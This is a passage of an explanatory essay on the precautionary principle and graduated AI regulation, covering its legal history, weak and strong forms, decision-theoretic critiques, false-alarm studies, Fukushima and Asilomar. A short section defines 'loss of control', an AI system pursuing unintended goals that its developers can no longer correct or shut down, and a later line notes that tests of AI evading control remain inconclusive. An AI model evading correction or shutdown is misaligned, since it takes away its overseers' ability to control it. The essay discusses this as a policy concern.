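# The Precautionary Principle, Tail Risk and the Case for Graduated AI Regulation

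## What is the precautionary principle, and what is graduated regulation?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a threat of grave harm can justify protective action before science has established the harm. Governments first wrote it into environmental law, and it now also shapes rules on food, chemicals and medicines, above all in Europe. Since the late 2010s some people who worry about artificial intelligence have appealed to it, and opponents of AI regulation have attacked it. Under graduated regulation, a developer's obligations rise or fall in set steps with its system's scale, its capability, or the evidence that it is dangerous.

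The precautionary principle and graduated regulation are separate ideas. A government can take a precaution by banning something outright, with no graduated steps. Fines that rise with a driver's speed are graduated, but they don't depend on the precautionary principle. Much of the argument over AI policy is about whether precaution is a good reason to regulate in steps.

### From German air pollution law to the European Commission

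The precautionary principle is usually traced to West Germany in the 1970s. Bourguignon (2015) recounts in *The precautionary principle*, written for the European Parliament, that the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle") emerged there while officials were preparing laws on air pollution. Sweden arguably applied the principle earlier. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 let authorities impose protective measures or even a ban without demonstrating that damage would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote.

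Germany's older duty of "danger prevention" obliges the state to stop environmental damage that it can foresee with reasonable probability. *Precautionary principle* (2021), published by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), explains that precaution also covers cases where knowledge of the damage, its likelihood or its cause is incomplete. In those cases, the state may act on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the risk then has to refute those indications.

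The precautionary principle entered international policy through agreements on the North Sea. The 4NSC Secretariat's *International Conferences on the Protection of the North Sea* records that expert advisers to the German government reported on the sea's environmental problems in June 1980, while admitting that empirical ecological evidence was hard to get. Ministers met in Bremen in 1984 and again in London in 1987. In the *Ministerial Declaration* (1987) of the Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea, eight governments and the European Commission accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before they had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. The declaration, one of the principle's founding texts, also contained both a demand for proof of harmlessness and a rule for tightening controls in response to evidence. From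 January 1989, nobody was to dump material in the sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and someone could show that the material posed no risk. The ministers also reaffirmed a rule from Bremen that governments should tighten emission controls or impose bans if monitoring showed the environment to be in poor condition.

The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It provides that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. In the same year, the Maastricht Treaty made the precautionary principle a basis of European environmental policy but did not define it.

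Some environmentalists wanted a stronger principle than the Rio Declaration's. In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what hurt them (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). Their statement put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

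Two years later the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned the idea into a procedure for administrators, partly to stop governments from using it to disguise protectionism. Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect, evaluate the science as fully as they can, and find that the data do not settle how large the risk is. Any measure they then take must be proportionate and consistent with what they do in similar cases. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They may not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response, and in some cases the right response is to do nothing. The OECD reports that critics complain the Commission did not specify how much scientific information should trigger the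 procedure or what level of risk is acceptable.

All these texts concern the environment and health. Applying the principle to AI therefore relies on analogy, and the OECD notes that its use outside environmental policy is contested.

### Weak and strong forms

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, which deals with AI directly, the economist Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions of the principle in circulation. Each can be split into four parts: the threat it covers, the state of knowledge it assumes, the response it calls for, and the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The table does this for three wordings that Kaivanto ranks by stringency. The last comes from the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder in 2002.

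| Form | Threat | State of knowledge | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Serious or irreversible damage | No full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures | Not assigned |
| Strong (Wingspread) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures, with no mention of cost | On the proponent |
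| Proof of no harm (Blackwelder) | Significant damage to others or to future generations | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | No activity for the time being | On the proponent, who must show that the damage will not occur |

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that is good at virology, and nobody knows whether it would help a terrorist. Under the weak form, a regulator cannot cite that uncertainty as a reason to delay affordable safety tests. Under the strong form, the company must first show that the release is safe. Under Blackwelder's wording, it must show that the damage will not happen. Kaivanto compares this with the criminal standard of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", which corresponds to a probability above 99% but below 100%. Read literally, Blackwelder's standard is 100%. No developer of a general-purpose model could meet it, so in practice it would ban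 such models.

Interpretations differ on how much the weak form requires. The OECD points out that the Rio wording only rules out an excuse for inaction, whereas the Wingspread wording creates a duty to act. Kaivanto reads Rio more strictly, as a requirement not to postpone a measure once its benefits exceed its costs. Costs still count even on that reading, so critics who say the principle ignores costs or contradicts itself are mainly targeting the stronger wordings.

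In practice, the law mixes these forms. European rules reverse the burden of proof for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which firms may not sell until they have done the scientific work. But the European Commission refused to make that a general rule and left it to be decided case by case. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* reviewed eight European directives and regulations. It found laws ranging from those that required good evidence of potential harm and used soft tools such as codes of practice to those that banned products on less evidence. A politician who promises "a precautionary approach to AI" could mean either kind of law.

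### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of full scientific certainty" covers several conditions that call for different treatment. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter summarizing the findings of a 2001 collection of case studies in belated regulation, gives a standard set of definitions. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no adequate basis for the probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Under *ignorance*, they don't know some of the possible outcomes.

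AI involves all of these. Missed tumours are a risk when a hospital uses an image classifier, because it can measure how often they occur, so long as its patients and scanners stay the same. The possible use of a chatbot to help build a biological weapon is a case of Knightian uncertainty, because it is easy to describe but there is no long record of such attempts from which to calculate a rate. Ignorance covers the failures of future systems that nobody has yet thought to test for.

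The European Environment Agency's example of ignorance is the ozone hole. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons for decades, in part because the chemicals were inert and less hazardous than what they replaced. Nobody had considered that they might deplete the ozone layer until 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism. The agency separates ignorance across a whole society from "institutional ignorance", where the relevant information exists but does not reach the people who decide. The distinction matters for AI because a developer may hold test results that a regulator has never seen. Better reporting can fix institutional ignorance, but not ignorance that the whole society shares.

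A regulator deciding under any of these conditions can err by restricting a harmless technology (a *false alarm*) or by permitting a harmful one (a *missed harm*). Blocking an AI tutor over fears that turn out to be baseless would be a false alarm, and letting it into schools where it damages children's mental health would be a missed harm. Kaivanto treats these as the type I and type II errors of statistics and asks which has the higher expected loss, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

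Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is harmful, and that permitting a harmful system would cause a loss of 1,000 units, while restricting a harmless one would cause a loss of 5. The expected loss is 10 from permission (0.01 × 1,000) and about 5 from restriction (0.99 × 5), so a regulator with no further evidence should restrict the system, even though it is 99% likely to be harmless. If the chance of harm is only 0.1%, the expected loss from permission falls to 1 while the loss from restriction stays at about 5, so the regulator should permit the system. Under Knightian uncertainty, the regulator has no such probability to use, and some theorists turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

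The European Environment Agency's case studies cannot show how often regulators miss real harms compared with how often they act on false alarms, because its researchers were looking for late lessons. Many of the cases, including asbestos, leaded petrol and mad cow disease, are missed harms, which can make missed harms seem like the usual mistake. The 2013 follow-up volume, which includes the agency's *More or less precaution?*, also examines 88 claimed false alarms.

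*Tail risk* is the risk from rare, extreme outcomes at the far end of a probability distribution. A customer-service chatbot that misquotes prices causes frequent small losses, which a company can average and budget for. The chance that an AI agent disables a national power grid is a tail risk, and years without such an event provide little evidence of how bad one would be.

### Rules that move in steps

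The precautionary principle leaves the choice of response largely open. In German law, as the Umweltbundesamt explains, the responses range from gathering information to prohibiting an activity, and legislators must decide among them. Graduated regulation arranges such responses in order and fixes in advance what moves a developer from one step to the next. That condition is called the *trigger*. Legislators can tie it to different things:

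- **Scale.** The usual measure for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and some AI laws already use it. It is only a stand-in for danger, though, and a small model may be capable of more than a large, older one.
- **Capability.** Here the trigger is what the system can do, for instance whether in tests it can guide a novice through the making of a pathogen. This is closer to what people fear. The price is that somebody has to design good tests, and the model must exist before anyone can run them.
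- **Evidence of danger.** Accidents, failed safeguards or new research findings move the developer up a step, and a good record or a better safeguard can move it down. Such evidence bears most directly on harm, but some of it may arrive only after the harm has happened.

A single law can combine them, with compute deciding who must run tests and the test results deciding what else the developer must do.

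Precautionary law has precedents for steps of this kind. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, a country with insufficient evidence may adopt a provisional measure, but it must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The European Commission took the same position in 2000 and added that how long a measure stays provisional depends on the progress of knowledge, not on a fixed period. The OECD cites wind-power planning around the capercaillie, a large grouse of the Black Forest, as an example of "gradated" precaution. For AI, Kaivanto proposes adding an amber light between red for restriction and green for permission. Under amber, regulators wait and monitor because the expected costs of wrongly restricting and wrongly permitting a system are not too far apart. One tool for this is the regulatory sandbox,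 a supervised trial that limits how long and how widely a firm may use a new system, which limits the damage while the firm and the regulator learn.

### Why people call AI's harms asymmetric

The argument from precaution is mostly about two extreme dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), rather than other worries such as lost jobs or deepfakes. *Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. *Mass-casualty misuse* means that people use AI to kill on a large scale, for example by using it to help make a biological weapon.

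Advocates of early regulation say that underestimating these dangers is worse than overestimating them. Suppose a government holds back a class of models for two years. If the models were safe, most of the medicines, software and income they would have brought would arrive two years late. If the models were dangerous and the government allowed their release, the loss might be permanent, and in the worst case no one would survive to learn from it. Kaivanto reports that these advocates argue against waiting for proof because by the time it comes, it will be too late to avoid the outcome.

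A regulator can weigh whether an action is reversible even when its consequences are unknown. The European Environment Agency observes that chemists knew from the start how long chlorofluorocarbons persist, and could have worked out that any problem with them would take many years to go away. Similarly, a developer that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies.

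The asymmetry is disputed, and the weak point is the claim that the gains can wait. A patient who dies during the two years never gets the medicine. A precaution may also remain in place after the reasons for it are gone. One criticism of the Commission's communication, collected by the OECD, is that officials assumed they could easily reverse a precautionary decision, when the technology may remain stigmatized. A delay in one country could also let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. That would be a *countervailing risk*, a danger that the precaution itself creates or leaves in place.

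Others reject the premise about losses. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. They drew on the policy writer Adam Thierer, whose rule, as Kaivanto quotes it, is to allow innovation unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and to deal with any problems later. That is reasonable advice if people would still be able to deal with the harm once it happened. Neither side can use a principle to settle whether AI could plausibly cause harm that leaves people unable to do so, because that is a question of fact.

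## Does the principle contradict itself or ignore costs?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Martin Peterson argue that the precautionary principle is flawed in itself and that governments should therefore never base decisions on it. Most opponents of precaution for AI argue only that it is the wrong rule for this technology, although they often borrow Sunstein's argument. Ahteensuu (2007), who defends the principle, distinguishes these two objections. A government could accept that the principle makes sense and still think it is the wrong rule for AI.

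### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Sunstein's target is the strong form. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he complains that it gives no guidance, because it rules out every option, including doing nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Under the strong form, a regulator must stop any activity that might cause harm unless someone shows that it will not.
2. Regulating can cause harm, and so can leaving things alone.
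3. Nobody can show in advance that either choice is harmless.
4. So the strong form rules out regulating, and it also rules out not regulating.

Drug approval shows the problem. Letting a new medicine onto the market after short trials may expose patients to undetected side effects, but insisting on long trials leaves other patients without the treatment, and some of them may die. The same problem arises with AI. The company in the earlier virology example cannot show that no terrorist will ever use its model, but a government that blocks the model cannot show that nobody will die for lack of a vaccine the model would have helped to design.

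Yet people who appeal to the strong form usually feel that it gives them guidance. Sunstein thinks this is because they look at only one side of the choice. One cause is loss aversion. People mind losing something they have more than missing a gain of the same size, so they notice deaths from a new drug more than deaths from its absence. Another cause is a belief that nature is benign, which makes people suspicious of man-made dangers and less attentive to natural ones, such as the next influenza pandemic. He adds that people overrate dangers that come easily to mind and often ignore how improbable a frightening outcome is.

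This is a good explanation of why the strong form is popular, but it does not answer the separate argument that some losses are permanent.

The objection works against the Wingspread statement but has much less force against the Rio Declaration, which takes costs into account. Sunstein does not object to the weak form, and in 2025 he returned to the question of when a regulator may rationally base a decision on the worst case. But the weak form gives little guidance on what to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that the familiar wordings leave open questions such as what counts as serious damage and how plausible a threat must be before it warrants action.

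### Steel's reply

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to fill those gaps in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same harm and evidence thresholds would not also count against it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent options.

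Suppose a government sets the harm threshold at a million deaths and the evidence threshold at a mechanism that specialists have described and partly tested, and the virology model meets both. The government could limit access to vetted laboratories for a year. That might slow some research, but nobody has described a mechanism by which it would kill a million people, so the precaution passes the same test. A permanent worldwide ban on AI in biology could leave people without defences against a natural pandemic, and pandemics have killed far more than a million people before. The ban fails the test if specialists can show that AI would make a large difference to those defences.

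This answers step 4 of Sunstein's argument, because the same rule can now allow one precaution and reject another. But someone has to choose the thresholds. A government that accepts very weak evidence will find some possible catastrophe in every option and be paralysed again, while one that demands very strong evidence will never act in time. Steel's version therefore depends on good reasons for the chosen thresholds, and people disagree about where to set them for AI.

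American officials reasoned this way about bacon, in a case Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat react in the body to form nitrosamines, which are carcinogens. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, and nobody had found a single preservative that could replace them. A ban would therefore have created a countervailing risk. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the formation of nitrosamines. It also began monitoring plants and gave technical help to those with problems. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines.

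### Peterson's proof

Peterson's objection would reach further than Sunstein's if it succeeded. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proposes conditions that any reasonable rule for decisions should meet. He then proves two theorems to show that no version of the principle can meet them when a decision may have fatal outcomes. The basic rule he tests is that if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the option less likely to do so. He combines it with three conditions:

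- Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, nobody should prefer the other.
- The Archimedean condition: people can trade ordinary benefits against the chance of catastrophe. If one option offers better odds of a good ordinary result, some non-negligible cut in the other option's chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.
- Total ordering: people can rank any two options, and their rankings fit together, so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.

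The conflict is mainly between the precautionary rule and the Archimedean condition. Suppose a government is choosing between two policies for releasing AI models. Each carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, but the looser policy would bring better medicines if no catastrophe occurred. By the Archimedean condition, lowering the stricter policy's chance of catastrophe to some level, say 0.9 in 1,000, would make it exactly as good as the looser one. But by the precautionary rule, the stricter policy is better if its chance of catastrophe is even slightly lower, so at 0.9 in 1,000 it would have to be both better than the looser policy and exactly as good.

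Those who want to keep the rule reject the Archimedean condition. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, which proves further results of this kind, acknowledges that people who find the conditions compelling will conclude that the principle is irrational, while its defenders may reject the conditions instead. But a government that rejected the Archimedean condition would have to give up a cure for cancer to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.000999. Few people would accept that, and no regulator behaves that way.

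*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) raises a different objection to the proof, that three of its premises assume the decision-maker knows all the possible states of the world. Regulators often turn to precaution because they don't know them all. Peterson replied, but Boyer-Kassem maintained the objection. Others had suggested that the proof fails when people cannot assign probabilities or when their values have no common measure. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to both situations, so neither seems to be an exception.

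A simpler reply is that the European Commission's procedure and Steel's version both require regulators to consider costs, so neither says they must always choose the option with the lower chance of catastrophe. Both allow trade-offs, so a regulator following either can satisfy the Archimedean condition. The proof does show that nobody can consistently give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe and also balance it against other goods. Advocates of AI regulation sometimes claim to do both. Peterson still saw a use for the principle, arguing in 2007 that it works better as a guide to what people should believe about a danger than as a rule for what they should do.

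### Permissionless innovation and the gains forgone

Opponents of precaution for AI propose a different default. An article in the Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls it *permissionless innovation*, which means letting people develop new technology mostly unhampered, then stepping in or compensating victims if something goes wrong. Adam Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) centers on the choice between this default and precaution. He grants that many hybrid approaches lie between them, but thinks the law's starting point is crucial. He would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a system.

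The *innovation principle* is milder. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019) defines it as the view that governments should assume that most innovations are beneficial and that market forces, lawsuits and existing laws can usually handle the risks. Governments should add new rules only where these will probably not be enough and the possible harm is more than minor. This is closer to the weak form of precaution than the rhetoric on both sides implies. The European Commission announced in 2018 that it would also apply an innovation principle to any new rules on AI.

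Castro and McLaughlin's case rests mainly on the gains that precaution would prevent or delay. They cite an estimate that self-driving vehicles could save the United States $900 billion a year through fewer crashes, and a PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast that AI could raise world output by 14% by 2030. Their medical examples are more concrete. Stanford researchers built software that analyses lung biopsies faster and more accurately than a top pathologist. Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of 700,000 people, could predict diseases such as schizophrenia that doctors find hard to foresee. Its developers could check its accuracy but often could not explain a particular prediction, so a rule that allowed only explainable AI would have kept it out of use.

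They also describe how rules can stop work without banning it. New York State required companies testing self-driving cars to pay for a state police escort to supervise the tests, and very little testing took place there. Requiring approval before release would be especially burdensome for machine-learning developers, because they update their systems often and might have to seek approval each time.

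These losses are real. If a technology would save 10,000 lives a year and turns out to be safe, delaying it by six months would lead to 5,000 preventable deaths. A regulator who ignores those deaths makes the mistake Sunstein describes. But such losses are a reason to weigh a precaution's drawbacks, which the Commission's procedure already requires, and to keep the precaution narrow. For example, a rule requiring developers of the largest models to test them for dangerous knowledge of pathogens would not delay a biopsy classifier.

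Many of the policies that Castro and McLaughlin attack are not good tests of the precautionary principle. A New York taxi group wanted to ban self-driving cars for 50 years because drivers would lose their jobs, and Chicago lawmakers proposed a ban for the same reason. Both proposals were meant to protect an industry and involved no scientific uncertainty. None of the 11 policies concerns a general-purpose model.

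The two authors also concede that the precautionary principle makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake can be catastrophic. So they accept the principle for some technologies but offer little support for denying that AI is one of them. They quote the head of a robotics company, who compared the chance of a scientist building a hostile AI to that of someone accidentally building a space station from Lego. They also quote a computer scientist who said that a robot takeover "has no chance of coming to pass". Both were talking about the AI of the 2010s, and neither quotation comes with an argument about more capable systems.

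In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that ordinary safety regulation depends on being able to identify what can go wrong and estimate how likely it is. She says regulators can do neither with confidence for generative AI. Rules written in advance may therefore guard against the wrong failures. This is a serious problem for a fixed list of requirements, but less so for rules that a regulator can change as the failures become known. It also gives no reason to expect the unforeseen failures to be small.

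### Deaths after the Fukushima shutdown

Whether precaution usually does more harm than it prevents is an empirical question, and earlier technologies provide some evidence. The critics' most striking example is Japan, which had stopped all its nuclear reactors within about 14 months of the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Power companies replaced the lost output by burning imported fossil fuels, and they raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions.

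In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used those price rises to estimate how many people the shutdown killed. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so they could compare places with large and small increases. They found that where prices rose more, households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. In Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold a little over a quarter of its population, they estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the national figure would be around 4,500. They compared this with roughly 1,200 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

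The mechanism is plausible and the design is reasonable. But the study's death count should be compared with the number of people who would have died if the reactors had kept running, not with the toll of the accident, which had already happened when Japan stopped its other reactors. That number depends on the chance of a second accident at plants whose defences against earthquakes and tsunamis officials had just learned to distrust. The chance may have been tiny, in which case the critics are right, but the study does not estimate it. However, the study's count also leaves out deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuel caused, so it may understate the shutdown's harm.

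The case also drew attention because it was extreme. Few precautions remove a large share of a country's electricity within 14 months. The study gives a concrete example of Sunstein's point by showing that a precaution can kill many people without anyone noticing at the time, but it cannot show how often that happens. A complete shutdown was also not the only precaution available. Japan later restarted reactors one at a time, after inspecting each under stricter rules.

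### Counting false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators have acted on dangers that were not real. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked each case against the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

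To count as a false alarm in their study, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have taken some binding measure, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. And later evidence must have given "high confidence", which they define as at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 met both:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return, and it did not.
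- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- From 1977 American law required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which officials believed could cause cancer in humans.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow irradiation of food, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

Hansen and Tickner judged that the risk was real in about a third of the cases. One was acid rain, which two books by critics of regulation had dismissed. A US government research programme found in 1996 that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. In another third, the evidence was inconclusive. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, claims that considered only one of a product's risks, or trade-offs between risks, as with nitrites.

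They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms. The numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. They upheld four of 88 *alleged* false alarms, which does not show what share of all precautionary rules were unnecessary. Most of the allegations came from just four publications, several of them polemics against regulation. Such a list will contain many weak accusations and miss unnecessary rules that nobody complained about. The missed harms in the comparison were also hand-picked.

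The count of false alarms also depends heavily on the definition, because proving that something is harmless is much harder than failing to find harm. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If half of the roughly 29 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on them, the count would rise from 4 to 18 or 19. The definition also leaves out harm from alarms that governments resisted. British parents kept children from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of a false link to autism, but the case is excluded because no health agency restricted the vaccine.

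Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, goes further and argues that the study counted many uncertain risks as "real". According to Cox, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. He points out that such criteria could hide false alarms even if there were many. One of the four publications started from a better sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Alan Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had identified, and reviewed them a generation later, when science had settled many of them. Cases chosen because they were controversial are less likely to be biased toward one outcome than cases chosen because they were mistakes.

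The swine flu case shows why acting on a false alarm may still have been reasonable. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the influenza of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and officials believed that a new strain had never appeared without a major epidemic following. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to producing vaccine. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. On money alone, a programme that prevented all of a loss that size would have been worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was more than about 2 to 3.5%.

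The government chose the wrong precaution. One member of its vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Others reportedly thought that distribution would then take too long. This was a real objection, because in 1957 the outbreak had arrived before most of the vaccine could be used. So the government went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people before it stopped, and some died as a result.

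Only two of the four confirmed false alarms, saccharin and food irradiation, involved limits on a product or technology. The other two were responses to diseases. Two cases provide almost no evidence about how often AI regulation will prove unnecessary.

### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

Castro and McLaughlin contrast the American government's decision to let the internet grow with Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops and ride-sharing apps. If Europe had been more precautionary in general, its slower technology sector might be evidence that precaution holds back technology. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested whether Europe had in fact been more precautionary.

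Earlier comparisons had relied on a few well-known cases. Hammitt and colleagues instead gathered every list of risks they could find in English, combined them into 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly. They scored each risk +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie.

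The average difference over all risks and years was very close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but by 2004 the difference was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The two were equally strict throughout on 33 of the 100 risks. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 and the United States on 14.

The political scientist David Vogel had instead concluded from detailed studies of selected cases that the United States was stricter until about 1990 and that Europe then overtook it. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), written by two co-editors and the researchers who drew the random sample, argues in reply that prominent cases mislead. Europe looks more cautious on genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States looks more cautious on mad cow disease,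 fine-particle pollution, smoking and terrorism. Only 5 of the 100 sampled risks followed the reversal Vogel described.

Random sampling removes that bias but creates other problems. The study gave every risk equal weight, so a strict rule on a trivial hazard counted as much as a strict rule on a deadly one. The researchers compared laws as written and ignored enforcement. They also scored a tie whenever they could not tell which side was stricter, including for 12 risks where they found no rules, which pulls the average towards zero. Since the lists came mostly from academic studies of how people perceive risk, they may not match the risks that matter most to an economy.

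Even so, governments in both Europe and America were cautious about some things and relaxed about others. This weakens the simple story that Europe chose precaution, America chose innovation, and their technology sectors show who was right. The study does not measure whether the caution did any good.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

None of these studies tests a precaution that was meant to be loosened as people learned more. The rules for recombinant DNA are the best-known example of such a precaution. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the most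 worrying experiments.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated danger of each type of experiment. They also agreed to keep deferring a few types, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

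The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for deadly germs. A second scale, biological containment, relied on weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. To some extent, scientists could work in a less secure room if they used a weaker bacterium. Experiments with DNA from apes and monkeys needed stricter containment than those with DNA from cold-blooded animals, because viruses hidden in primate DNA seemed more likely to infect people. At that stage, these rankings were mostly informed guesswork.

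Researchers then tested the guesses. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could not easily become an epidemic germ. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria inside a P4 laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt.

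Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, much of the 1976 regime would probably count as a false alarm, though it did fairly little harm. Some laboratories lost time and had to build expensive rooms, but a company made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. A permanent ban based on the same fears would have done far more harm.

Asilomar, which some people cite as a successful model for AI, went well partly because the feared organisms turned out to be harmless. The episode therefore cannot show whether the containment would have held if they had been dangerous. The agency that funded much of the research also had unusual power over the field because it could withdraw the money. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Most importantly, biologists could test a specific fear by building the suspect organism in a sealed room and checking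 whether it made mice ill. Tests of whether an AI system would evade its developers' control have been much less conclusive so far.

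## When is it rational to choose by the worst case?

Biologists who feared recombinant DNA could measure its risk by running experiments. A regulator without such a test may have no probability to use in an expected-loss calculation. The regulator can still use maximin, a rule that requires no probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The best-known defence of this rule dates from 1971 and comes from political philosophy. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He argues that they would choose principles that guarantee a tolerable life even in the worst place. To explain the rule, he gives a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

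| Decision | Circumstance A | Circumstance B | Circumstance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Under maximin, a person chooses decision 3 because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the others could result in losses of $700 or $800. Someone who knew that circumstance C was almost certain would choose decision 2 instead and expect to gain about $1,400.

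Rawls thinks maximin is usually a bad rule. He asks readers to compare an option that pays either 0 or *n* with one that pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, a person following maximin turns down a chance of 1,000 to make sure of getting a thousandth. Rawls accepts that this becomes irrational once *n* is large enough. He thinks the rule is plausible only in situations with three features:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
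2. The person choosing cares very little about gains above the floor that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three hold to a high degree.

### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner argued that a government should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold. In one of his examples, you choose between two options with unknown odds. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and with the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. The extra $50 matters so little next to being shot that almost anyone would take the second.

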